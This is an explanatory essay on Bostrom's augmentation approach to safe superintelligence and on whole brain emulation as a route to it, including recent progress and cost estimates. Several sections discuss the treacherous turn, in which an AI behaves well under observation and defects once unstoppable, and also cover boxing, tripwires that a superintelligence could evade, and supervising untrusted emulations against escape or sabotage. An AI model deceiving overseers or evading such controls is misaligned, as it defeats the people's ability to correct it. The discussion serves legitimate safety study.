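# Enhancing well-motivated minds as a route to safe superintelligence, from brain emulation to cyborgism

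## The 2014 proposal: start with acceptable motives, then add intelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a proposed method he called augmentation. Developers would start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a particular person or a software copy of that person, and make it smarter, rather than build good motives into a machine from scratch. The aim is to create a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field) that would not turn against its makers.

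He gave the idea little more than a page. Work on brain emulation, on raising the intelligence of living people and on connecting brains to computers fits it directly. Several proposals from machine learning have the same structure, though not all of them came from it: giving a human supervisor a team of AI assistants, training AI to imitate how a person thinks, running many fast copies of a safety researcher, and cyborgism, in which a person supplies the goals and a language model supplies extra thinking.

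### The control problem

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act in its interest but cannot be sure that the agent will. In chapter 9 of the book, Bostrom finds two such problems in any project to build a superintelligence. The first is that the sponsor has to trust the human developers. Ordinary management methods such as background checks, version control and independent auditors help with this, though they slow the project and cost money. The second is that the project has to trust the finished system. Bostrom calls this the control problem, and he thought it needed new techniques.

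His reason is that testing is unreliable. Engineers normally try a product in the laboratory, then in small field studies, and stop if something goes wrong. An AI that can plan may work out that good behaviour will get it released, behave well while it is weak, and change course once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Because it is possible, good behaviour under observation is poor evidence of what the system will do later. The developers must also have their safeguard in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may have a lead so large that no one can effectively oppose it, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage.

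He divides the possible safeguards into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

Capability control includes boxing, which cuts the system off from the world except for a narrow channel. The weak point is the person at the other end, whom the system may win over. Stunting limits the system to slow hardware or little information. A system that isn't stunted enough may find a way to improve itself, but stunting it too much makes it useless to its developers while somebody else builds the dangerous one. Tripwires shut the system down when a diagnostic test detects suspicious activity, though a superintelligence might evade any detector humans can devise, and impatient managers might switch the system back on.

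Incentive methods reward the system for cooperating. In one that Bostrom describes, the developers make the AI want secret number sequences, which serve as reward tokens, and hand these over one at a time while it behaves. They also bound its utility so that the next token is always worth 99% of all the satisfaction still open to it. Bostrom concludes that the AI will cooperate if cooperating carries a risk below 1% of losing the next token and rebelling carries a risk of at least 2%. This follows because cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the available utility, while rebellion is worth at most 0.98, if a successful rebel gets everything and a failed one gets nothing. The margin could be as thin as one part in ten thousand, and it disappears if the AI doubts that the humans will hand over the tokens. The scheme also assumes that developers can decide what the AI wants,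 which is the aim of the other class of methods.

Bostrom lists four kinds of motivation selection:

- Direct specification: developers write down the rules or the goal that the system is to follow.
- Domesticity: developers give the system modest goals, such as answering questions with as little effect on the world as possible.
- Indirect normativity: developers specify a procedure for finding the right values, for example working out what people would want after long and careful thought, and leave the system to carry it out.
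- Augmentation: developers start from a mind with acceptable motives and increase its intelligence.

Augmentation is appealing in large part because direct specification goes so badly. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, and Bostrom asks what counts as harm, how to weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to a few, and what counts as a human being. A single goal is no easier to specify. An AI told to maximise pleasure over pain needs a correct theory of which physical processes produce pleasure, and a small mistake could lead it to fill the universe with computations that produce no feeling. A human being already has an enormous amount of this knowledge without having written it down.

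### What Bostrom wrote about augmentation

According to the start of the passage on pages 142 and 143, augmentation is no use for a newly created "seed AI", a program that starts out limited and then improves itself, because such a program has no acceptable motives to build on. Seed AI is a type of de novo AI, which people design or train from scratch rather than copy from a brain.

The method is available for other routes to superintelligence, and Bostrom names four. Whole brain emulation would reproduce a particular brain in software, closely enough that the resulting program, an emulation, thinks and acts as that person would. Biological enhancement would raise the intelligence of living people, for instance through their genes or with drugs. Brain–computer interfaces would link a brain directly to a machine. Networks and organizations would become more intelligent as groups by giving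 their members better ways to share knowledge and work together. All four start with ordinary human beings, whom Bostrom calls a "normative nucleus" because they already contain a representation of human value.

Neuromorphic AI falls outside this approach because it borrows principles from the brain without copying any person. A neuromorphic system could have very brain-like circuitry without having any person's motives.

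Bostrom writes that the attraction of augmentation may grow in proportion to despair at the other approaches. Building motives for a seed AI that stay safe through repeated self-improvement is difficult, particularly if the first attempt has to succeed, whereas augmentation at least starts from motives that are familiar and human-like. That is a weaker recommendation than it may sound. On page 142 he asks for an "acceptable" motivation system, but in his summary table on page 143 he asks for one that is "substantially human or benevolent". Motives can easily be human without being benevolent, and many people whose motives are thoroughly human should not have unlimited power.

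The drawback he identifies is that enhancement could corrupt a mind's motives. Human motivation is "complex, evolved, kludgy, and poorly understood" (a kludge is a clumsy fix that happens to work), and an enormous increase in intelligence may damage it. An imperfect emulation might keep a person's intellect but lose parts of their personality. Biological enhancement might also change motives subtly, though perhaps to a lesser degree. A smarter organization might treat outsiders or its own members worse. He gives no separate mechanism for brain–computer interfaces and doesn't estimate how likely the damage is for any of the four methods.

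Value drift is any change in what a mind wants, over time or across modifications. Value corruption is the harmful kind of drift, which the original mind would reject on informed reflection. A hospital might promote a kind and conscientious ward nurse until she runs the whole place. After some years of controlling the budget and the waiting lists, she thinks about patients mostly as averages. Her younger self, shown the figures, might well agree to close a half-empty ward to shorten the queue for surgery, so that change in priorities is drift without corruption. If she has also learned to hide bad results to protect her position, that is corruption, because her younger self would reject it however much she knew. Some of what she wanted changed as she gained power and her surroundings changed, though nobody altered her brain.

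Bostrom adds that a project's sponsor would find it hard to get any guarantee about the final motives of an enhanced mind. He suggests that an AI with a mathematically well-specified and elegant design might be more transparent, and that people might even be able to verify important parts of it formally. But the leading AI systems built since 2014 are large neural networks, which acquire their behaviour in training and whose inner workings researchers can read only in part. Bostrom had noted, on page 137, that some neural networks are opaque and that this might be a reason to avoid them. Human minds are no easier to verify than they were, so augmentation's disadvantage on transparency is smaller than it looked in 2014 only because the leading AI systems are less transparent than the design he described.

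Bostrom ends by noting that developers may have no choice about whether to use augmentation. It does not apply if the first superintelligence is an AI, and many of the other motivation methods do not apply if superintelligence arrives by another route. An opinion about augmentation is therefore mainly useful to people who can still influence which technology comes first. Bostrom returns to that influence in chapter 14, where he asks whether anyone should promote emulation research.

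### Early reactions

The legal philosopher John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, part of a series of blog posts on the book, thought that augmentation "leaves a lot to be desired" as a solution to the control problem. Only one of his two reasons involves a change in values. The other is that a series of enhancements may exaggerate the starting mind's existing biases or flaws, so it might be wonderful to enhance a Florence Nightingale but a nightmare to enhance a Hitler. A Hitler could cause a catastrophe just by becoming more effective at what he already wants, and the same holds on a smaller scale for the ordinary vanity or favouritism of a decent person.

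Danaher's other reason is that the process itself may corrupt a benevolent mind. His example is a super-rational human being who becomes an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into existence, and who decides that the annihilation of humanity would be the morally best outcome. The case is harder than he acknowledges, because this person may still care about suffering exactly as before and have merely followed the argument further than anyone else could. It is then unclear whether her values have changed at all. It is also unclear who should do the informed reflecting, since the original person cannot follow the argument and the enhanced one has already accepted it. For people who would be horrified by the conclusion, it is therefore not enough that augmentation preserves the starting mind's values. Those values must also lead to conclusions they can accept when thought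 through much further, and no one can check that in advance by asking the person.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ran an online superintelligence reading group when the book came out in the United States. The group reached the motivation methods in its fourteenth week, in December 2014, and the organiser asked whether augmentation sounded better or worse than the other methods.

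Two participants who replied were sceptical, arguing that small physical changes to a brain can alter a person's character. One pointed to brain injuries and argued that extra abilities might destabilise the processes that keep an emulation of a decent person in check, and that augmentation on its own was therefore riskier than the other methods. The other claimed, without giving a source, that up to a third of prison inmates in the United States have a neurological condition affecting the frontal cortex or the amygdala, regions involved in self-control and emotion. He added that small errors in a simulated brain could accumulate. Injuries are an imperfect guide to enhancement because they are unplanned and untested damage, but they do show that character depends on physical details that intelligence tests would not detect.

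The participant who had raised brain injuries also suggested, departing from Bostrom, that the starting point need not be human. An engineered AI with years of testing behind it might be safer to enhance than an emulation, because its makers could trace its values and safeguards, which they could not do with an emulation. Bostrom had ruled out augmentation for a seed AI because a new program has no motives worth keeping, but that reason doesn't apply to a program people already trust. If they trust it because of how it behaved in tests, however, the treacherous turn is again a risk.

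Another reader of the book doubted the human starting point for a different reason. He argued that an emulation would inherit the evolved traits of human brains, including strong resistance to giving one's labour away to an employer. Altruism survives in humans mostly as help for relatives, display or an exchange of favours, so on his view a human brain is a poor starting point for a sponsor who wants a selfless superintelligent servant. The objection has less force if the aim is, as Bostrom framed it, a superintelligence with decent values of its own.

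### Four questions for any proposal of this kind

The passage and the replies to it leave four things to find out about any scheme that starts from trusted motives and adds capability:

1. Are the starting motives acceptable?
2. Does the enhancement preserve those motives?
3. Would the result be capable enough, and ready early enough, to matter?
4. Does pursuing the scheme bring something more dangerous forward?

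Whether the starting motives are acceptable depends on who is choosing and for what role. A temperament that suits a colleague whom others can contradict or dismiss may not suit a mind that nobody can overrule. Developers can look at the person's life so far, which is good evidence about their motives before enhancement but much weaker evidence about their motives afterward. Whether the motives survive enhancement is therefore a separate question, and in most of these proposals the harder one.

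Preserving a mind's motives can also conflict with enhancing it quickly. Developers who enhance a mind in small steps and check it after each one are more likely to notice corruption before it gets far, but they take longer. Bostrom's point about forced choices applies to them, because if others build a superintelligent de novo AI first, the carefully enhanced human will come too late to influence the outcome.

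The question about danger concerns a scheme's side effects on everyone else. A scheme built around admirable motives can still make things worse if its research gives other developers a tool they would otherwise have lacked. For brain emulation, the obvious candidate is neuromorphic AI, since a laboratory that learns how brains compute may be able to build a brain-like machine well before it can copy a person.

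## Why brain emulation was thought safer than building AI from scratch

The argument that emulation is the safer route to superintelligence predates Bostrom's book by several years. Its technical basis was *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), in which Anders Sandberg and Bostrom set out what it would take to copy a particular human brain into software. They proposed recording the brain's structure with many automated machines working in parallel, using methods such as electron microscopy that destroy the tissue as they scan it. Laboratory experiments on neurons would provide data on how the cells behave, which the images cannot show. Researchers would build models from both kinds of data, use the models to decide which experiments to run next, and repeat until the models were good enough.

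Emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of how thinking works. Bostrom later wrote that researchers would only need to know how to model small parts of the brain, such as each type of neuron. Emulation is attractive for safety because the copy would have the person's values.

### A platform for building safe AI

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon compared emulation with other ways of reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with the general abilities of a human). She called emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AIs, because they would have human values and might care whether the rest of us survive. She added that this has downsides, and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

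Salamon didn't think a world of emulations would last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers on fast computers can design it sooner. People could also try out variations on an emulated brain and copy any that worked across all the available machines. A clan of copies of one person might take over, economically or by hacking. So she thought emulation was an unstable stage on the way to one of four lasting outcomes: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion (AI rapidly designing better AI), or an uncontrolled one. She thought passing through that stage probably improves the odds of a good outcome.

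Salamon's main reason was lead time. She put the United States four years ahead of the next country in building the nuclear bomb. An emulation project with the same lead, running its researchers a thousand times faster than real time, would have four thousand subjective years to design safeguards. Developers could also test an emulation repeatedly from the same saved state and give it only carefully defined roles. Salamon conceded that moral objections might rule this out. A dictator could use the same technique to restart his officials from a saved copy whenever their goals began to change.

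Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, a 2011 abstract, named three mechanisms by which emulations could make later AI safer:

- People already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could choose whom to copy, and design institutions with the right incentives, in advance.
- Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier to monitor later and less humanlike AI.
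- Fast emulations would have much more thinking time for each unit of computing power, so AI designers would have more reason to work from theory and less to rely on brute force.

An eight-hour computing job would feel like eleven months to a researcher running at a thousand times human speed, which is a good reason to think carefully before starting it. But the figure of four thousand years covers only thinking time, and a safety team that needs to train AI systems and see how they behave would spend most of those years waiting for results.

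The abstract also reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI and related technologies. The "vast majority" believed that emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Salamon gave no count, and the participants were not a random sample of experts. The poll also didn't cover the harder question of whether anyone could make emulation come first, which Salamon said in her talk was the part she was most uncertain about. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI.

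### Untrustworthy emulations as workers

Salamon's case depends on an emulation behaving as the original person would, even in untested situations. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considered what happens if the first useful emulations are less faithful than that. They might loosely resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom developers had altered bit by bit, often in novel ways, to make them work better. A business or state that waited for saner emulations would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage, and the longer the wait, the more likely someone would deploy the flawed ones widely.

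He proposed shortening the wait by having low-fidelity emulations do the research still needed for high-fidelity ones, while humans supervised them to prevent escape or sabotage. Trustworthy emulations on hardware a hundred times faster could do everything a human development team does a hundred times faster, or somewhat less if they had to wait for other programs. Untrusted ones would lose some of that speed waiting for their supervisors.

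How much of their speed advantage the emulations lose depends on how much of the work is checking. Suppose, for illustration, that a project would take people ten years and that 5% of the work is checking, which humans must do at human speed. The checking takes six months and the emulations finish everything else in about five weeks, so the project goes roughly 17 times faster instead of 100. If checking is 20% of the work, the project takes a little over two years, which is about five times faster. Shulman argued that large speedups were still possible, and on these numbers that seems right.

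The weaker point is the quality of the checking. The emulations are building another mind, and a small distortion in a model of a neuron might change that mind's loyalties without changing its test results. Supervisors would have to notice such a distortion in work they could not have done themselves in the time available. Unlike a prison warden, they can restart a worker or give one task to several copies that cannot communicate. But copies of the same damaged mind may all independently decide on the same sabotage, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the work is sound than agreement between strangers would be. Another objection is that the plan puts confused and possibly suffering minds to work under guard.

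### Bostrom's doubts

Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, was lukewarm about promoting emulation. In chapter 14 of his book, he examines three advantages that people claim for it.

One argument is that we would understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's, because we have long experience of human minds. Bostrom finds this plausible for an emulation as first scanned. But we can't tell from that experience how the emulation will respond to changes meant to make it smarter, and an AI engineered by careful programmers might be no less predictable in that respect.

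Another argument is that emulations would inherit human motives. Bostrom again worries that the copies might not be faithful, and adds that even a person chosen for exceptional virtue may act differently when superhumanly enhanced and offered a chance of world domination. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation, he thought it likely that a cruder process would produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before anyone managed a faithful copy.

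The remaining claim is that emulation would bring a slower takeoff, the rise from human-level machines to superintelligence. Emulations use computing power inefficiently, so there may be less spare hardware for them to run on, and they might outdo humans only in speed and numbers. Bostrom was not sure this would slow the takeoff. *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's notes on this chapter, suggests that progress in emulation might even be unusually abrupt. The pace may depend largely on which technology is ready last. If it is computers, the first emulations will be slow and few. If it is scanning or modelling, cheap machines will be ready to run a great many copies as soon as one emulation works. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* records Bostrom's point that the order of the three technologies also affects how much warning people get.

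He also raises the problem of a "second transition." Mature AI would be more powerful than emulation, so somebody will probably build it even if emulations come first. Starting with emulations therefore means going through two dangerous transitions, rather than only the one to AI.

Emulations might make the later transition to AI safer. They would narrow the gap in ability between the AI and whoever has to control it, and they could make far better use of a lead. In Bostrom's example, a project is six months ahead of its rivals and its emulations run 100,000 times faster than people, which gives them fifty thousand years to work on the control problem. He assumes that these emulations are cooperative, patient and focused on safety, and so assumes away much of what worried Shulman. On balance he thought that emulations would reduce the risk from AI, but that it was "very unclear" whether the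 reduction would outweigh the risk of the extra transition.

Bostrom's other objection is that people who set out to build emulations may get something else. He uses "technology coupling" to mean that developing one technology reliably leads to another. Emulation research would produce much anatomical data and better models of brain circuits, and someone could probably use these to build neuromorphic AI before anyone had a complete emulation. AI researchers have borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour before, for artificial neurons and for reinforcement learning (training by reward). Bostrom expected neuromorphic AI to be worse, on average, than AI built on other principles. As with an emulation, its makers could assemble it from copied pieces without understanding the whole, but it would lack the human motives an emulation would have.

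So he thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone who is very pessimistic about humans controlling AI, isn't too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. That person would also want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late, and would be comfortable with an outcome with many competing powers.

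### The two transitions in numbers

Bostrom did not assign probabilities to any part of this argument. The probabilities below are invented, only to show how its parts fit together.

Let the risk of catastrophe from building AI directly be 0.30. Let the transition to emulations carry a risk of 0.10, and call the risk of the later transition to AI *r*. The world meets the later risk only if it survives the earlier one, which happens with probability 0.90, so the total risk of going through emulations is

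0.10 + 0.90 × *r*.

For this to be less than 0.30, *r* must be less than 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. The emulations have to cut the risk from AI by roughly a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.22, just to make up for the danger of creating them. If creating them carries a risk of only 0.02, *r* has to be below about 0.29, and if that risk is 0.20, *r* has to be below 0.125.

If emulations halve the later risk from 0.30 to 0.15, the total risk by way of emulation is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.235, which is 0.065 lower than the risk of building AI directly. But if the research yields neuromorphic AI instead, with an assumed risk of 0.50, the risk is 0.20 higher than that of building AI directly. A research programme that leads to one or the other therefore increases the expected risk if the chance of neuromorphic AI arriving first exceeds about 25%. Even if emulations made the later transition perfectly safe,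 that threshold would rise only to 50%.

The answer changes for a pessimist. Someone who puts the risk of direct AI at 0.80 and of neuromorphic AI at 0.90, and who thinks emulations would halve the later risk to 0.40, gets a total risk of 0.46 for the emulation route. Success then lowers the risk by 0.34 and failure raises it by only 0.10, so the research is worth doing even if it is three times as likely to end in neuromorphic AI as in emulation. So much of the disagreement about emulation is about how dangerous ordinary AI is. The calculation leaves out timing, however. If the research also makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, there is less time to prepare, and failure raises the risk by more.

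### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed that neuromorphic AI is the worst of the three but thought Bostrom was too pessimistic about emulation. He drew expected safety as a J-shaped curve that falls from de novo AI to neuromorphic AI, because an AI becomes messier and harder to align with any chosen values as it becomes more like a brain. The curve turns sharply upward very close to a real brain, because a copy of a person already has that person's values.

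Eth thought that creating emulations carried little risk and would greatly reduce the later risk. He gave several reasons for the small initial risk. Brains tolerate minor damage, so small errors in an emulation may be harmless, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial people. An emulation would also find it harder to improve itself quickly than an AI built from scratch would, because brains are messy. Finally, seven billion human-level minds existed when he was writing, and none had taken over the world.

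That last comparison understates the risk. Those seven billion people disagree with each other, live at the same speed and cannot be copied. A million fast copies of one ambitious person would have none of these limits. The point about minor damage is also only partly reassuring, because brain injuries can change a person's character.

For the later transition, Eth expected that people would mostly choose to copy those they considered more ethical than themselves, especially while the technology was new and publicly debated. Such emulations could do careful work on AI safety at high speed and supply much more human feedback for teaching an AI values. If they couldn't make a safe AI, he argued, ordinary humans would be even less likely to. He acknowledged that commercial competition might select for profitable workers instead of ethical ones.

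His answer to the neuromorphic problem was to speed up research selectively. He favoured work on nanoscale neural probes, devices not yet developed that would record activity inside a living brain at a scale finer than a single cell. He doubted that the roadmap's scanning and laboratory experiments could capture enough detail, because so much of the brain's processing happens within cells and synapses. Emulation would therefore probably need the probes, whereas a neuromorphic designer could work from general principles and invent the rest.

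The probes would also help neuromorphic AI get ahead of de novo AI, which seems to count against them. Eth replied that emulation and neuromorphic AI need similar technology, so they would probably arrive close together, with de novo AI arriving well before or well after both. Speeding up the brain-based technologies by a few years could then easily change which of them came first, but would be less likely to move neuromorphic AI ahead of de novo AI. This argument is sensible if the brain-based technologies are ahead. If de novo AI is well ahead, the probes would arrive too late to change the order. Saad (2025) describes progress toward detailed emulations as modest compared with that of the leading AI companies, with human emulations perhaps decades off.

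### Partial emulations come first

Bostrom thought it debatable how closely emulation and neuromorphic AI are linked. In a recent forum post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that any serious attempt at emulation will almost certainly produce something dangerous first. He is very worried about ordinary AI and thinks a finished human emulation would be extremely helpful, so one would expect him to favour the research based on the calculation above.

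He objects to the intermediate stages on the way to a finished emulation. He defines a partial emulation as anything on a computer that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, which would include an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. Some features of the brain are much harder to measure than others, so researchers will have many of the pieces long before they have all of them. AI companies can combine those pieces with machine learning and train the result to be useful, without needing to keep it human.

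He also points out that the plan to rescue the world with emulations works only if a human emulation can do something decisive that the AI companies' systems cannot yet do. But then its makers must have worked out how to put that ability into a computer, where others can copy it, before the emulation was complete and trustworthy.

Defenders of emulation research answered Benson-Tilsen in the discussion under the post. One said that a sensible project would start with fruit flies and mice, then move on to small primates before attempting a human. He argued that emulation has a clearer measure of progress than most AI safety research, because ordinary scientists could test whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse, and he was confident that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that the danger is somebody else taking the mouse's cortex, making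 it vastly larger and training it. The defender responded that a superintelligence grown from an emulated chimpanzee would at least be more likely to treat us well than one grown from a language model. That doesn't answer the objection, because whoever takes the chimpanzee's learning machinery need not keep its temperament.

His argument that leaks would matter little was more persuasive. He argued that either governments ban AI research or companies reach superintelligence anyway, and that a leak from a brain laboratory wouldn't change much in either case. He also doubted that a detailed scan would reveal how intelligence works, since researchers can read every activation in today's AI models and still cannot explain them. Benson-Tilsen replied that leaks matter most during a ban. A long pause could fail because people keep discovering better algorithms, and emulation research is a way of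 discovering them, even if it isn't called AI research. A company can also train a borrowed component without understanding it.

Another commenter agreed with him about projects that aim at a complete human emulation but defended connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. This commenter argued that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is the dangerous part, and that small laboratory studies can already measure most of what a large map would show about it. On this view, human drives such as compassion depend on a few thousand specialised groups of neurons elsewhere, and scientists characterise only about ten of these a year. A wiring map would show which groups to study first, which might help people give an AI decent motives without making it more capable. Benson-Tilsen partly accepts this argument for connectomics alone, though he thinks publishing a map would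 probably make partial emulations easier to build. This hope is narrower than Salamon's, because connectomics would provide knowledge about human motives but no emulated people to do the safety work.

A recent memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, calls the safety case "weak" and says there is no clear sign that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI. It argues that most of the value of investing in emulation now depends on a global moratorium on AI giving the technology time to mature, and on emulations then greatly reducing the risk, both of which it calls unlikely. The defender of animal emulations also thought the research most worth funding under a moratorium, which is when Benson-Tilsen thinks a leak would do the most damage.

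## Whether brain emulation could arrive in time, and at what cost

Salamon and Bostrom pictured emulations that arrive before advanced AI or at about the same time, and that run a thousand or even 100,000 times faster than people. More recent estimates put human emulation decades away, probably after AI has matched human abilities, and suggest that the first emulations would run at close to human speed.

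### Scanning and functionalization

Making an emulation involves two largely separate jobs. Scanning records which neurons in a particular brain connect to which, through what kind of synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another), and how strongly. Functionalization means working out the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time. A scan can't be run without those rules, which on their own could at best produce a generic brain.

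A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of mapping these connections. Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. It can also show which proteins a synapse contains, which electron microscopy mostly cannot. Those proteins help determine how the synapse behaves.

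Functionalization gets harder as the timescale gets longer. Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, through processes that biologists have understood for decades. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain grows and removes synapses over days and weeks. These slower changes depend on molecular processes that scientists understand much less well. They are also hard to observe, because the methods that show synapses clearly enough destroy the tissue, so researchers can image a synapse in detail only once.

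An emulation with the fast responses and none of the slow changes is "frozen", meaning its connections keep the strengths they had when the brain was scanned. It might recognise a face or finish a sentence, and behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn, adapt or form new memories. A frozen copy of a mathematician might follow the next line of a proof but forget the first line by the bottom of the page. It could not do even an afternoon of AI safety research, though neuroscientists could still learn a lot from studying it.

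Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. This matters for safety because a simulation might behave like the person only in the situations someone tested, whereas there is reason to trust an emulation in other situations too.

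### Worms, fish, flies and mice

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has faithfully emulated it. The obstacle is a lack of data on how the neurons behave, not a lack of computing power. Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, writes in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it is free to crawl, because a crawling worm bends and swings its head too much for software to follow.

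The same shortage affects every larger animal. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to separate individual electrical signals. Recording has improved about a hundredfold since the 2008 roadmap, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is sampled. Wiring diagrams have improved faster, with the cost per neuron falling from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

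In 2024, researchers completed the wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The neuroscientist Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned it into a running model the same year. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that they gave every neuron identical properties and set each connection's strength to its number of synapses times a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they stimulated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the feeding circuits much as it does in real flies. That is surprisingly good for such a crude model, and it suggests that wiring alone contains a lot of information about function. But flies' brains are very similar to one another, and much of their behaviour is built into the wiring, whereas mammals depend more on learning. Success in a fly is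 therefore only limited evidence that the same shortcut would work for a person.

A collaboration between Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish during behaviour and then scanned the same animal's brain. Such matched data are rare, and they let modellers check whether the wiring predicts the activity. In mice, which have about 70 million neurons, researchers have models only of particular regions. The Allen Institute, a non-profit in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that one of these models covers 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex, or about a third of one percent of the brain's neurons.

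The closest thing to a model of a human brain is a simulation of 86 billion neurons that researchers at Fudan University ran on 14,000 graphics chips in 2024 as a test of hardware. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The simulation did not copy any particular person's brain. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have.

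### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly and released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. When the virtual fly touched sugar or got dust on its antennae, Eon's program activated the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model. After the model had run for 15 milliseconds, the program read a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and translated their activity into an instruction like "walk forward". Separate software, which could already generate walking and grooming movements, moved the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons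 in the nerve cord do that work, and Eon had modelled none of them. A short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it finds sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reported. A virtual fly's ability to walk is therefore no evidence that the brain model driving it resembles a fly's brain. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia who was not involved in her work, added that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

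Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

A more useful advance came later in 2026, when Janelia, with help from Google, released the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and it includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked. Enthusiasts soon released demonstrations in which it appeared to play video games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement. In several, a flexible learning program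 produced the behavior and the connectome was irrelevant. He thinks the nerve cord could transform later simulations, because a model brain could then control a body through the fly's own motor wiring, but he says nobody has uploaded a fly.

### Dates and budgets

Schons thinks researchers could produce a well-tested emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and gives them wide error bars. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the work could take ten years longer for the mouse and 20 to 50 years longer for humans, which could delay the first human emulation until the late 2090s.

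The budget for a human emulation may be too low even by his own figures. He estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, so completing an emulation for tens of billions would require those prices to fall a long way, which they might. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks one could be completed in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein labels that give neurons distinct colours, and Google software that cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. These advances don't provide the missing recordings of neural activity, and he expects that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible for now, so researchers would have to infer much of what neurons do from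 their structure and chemistry.

The first human emulation would probably be a generic model. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the emulation would not have any particular person's memories or character. Augmentation needs a mind with known and acceptable motives, so a generic emulation would not be enough.

The Allen Institute also describes human emulation as a few decades away. Its investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report, so this isn't independent confirmation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Because the field is so small, a large increase in funding could change the dates, though new laboratories take years to build.

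### The Foresight workshops and cheaper copies

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, held workshops in 2023 and 2024 that revived the idea of emulation as a response to AI risk. The workshops were premised on the possibility that AI would arrive much sooner than earlier writers on emulation had assumed. Advocates hoped that a concentrated effort could still produce software minds with human values in time to help.

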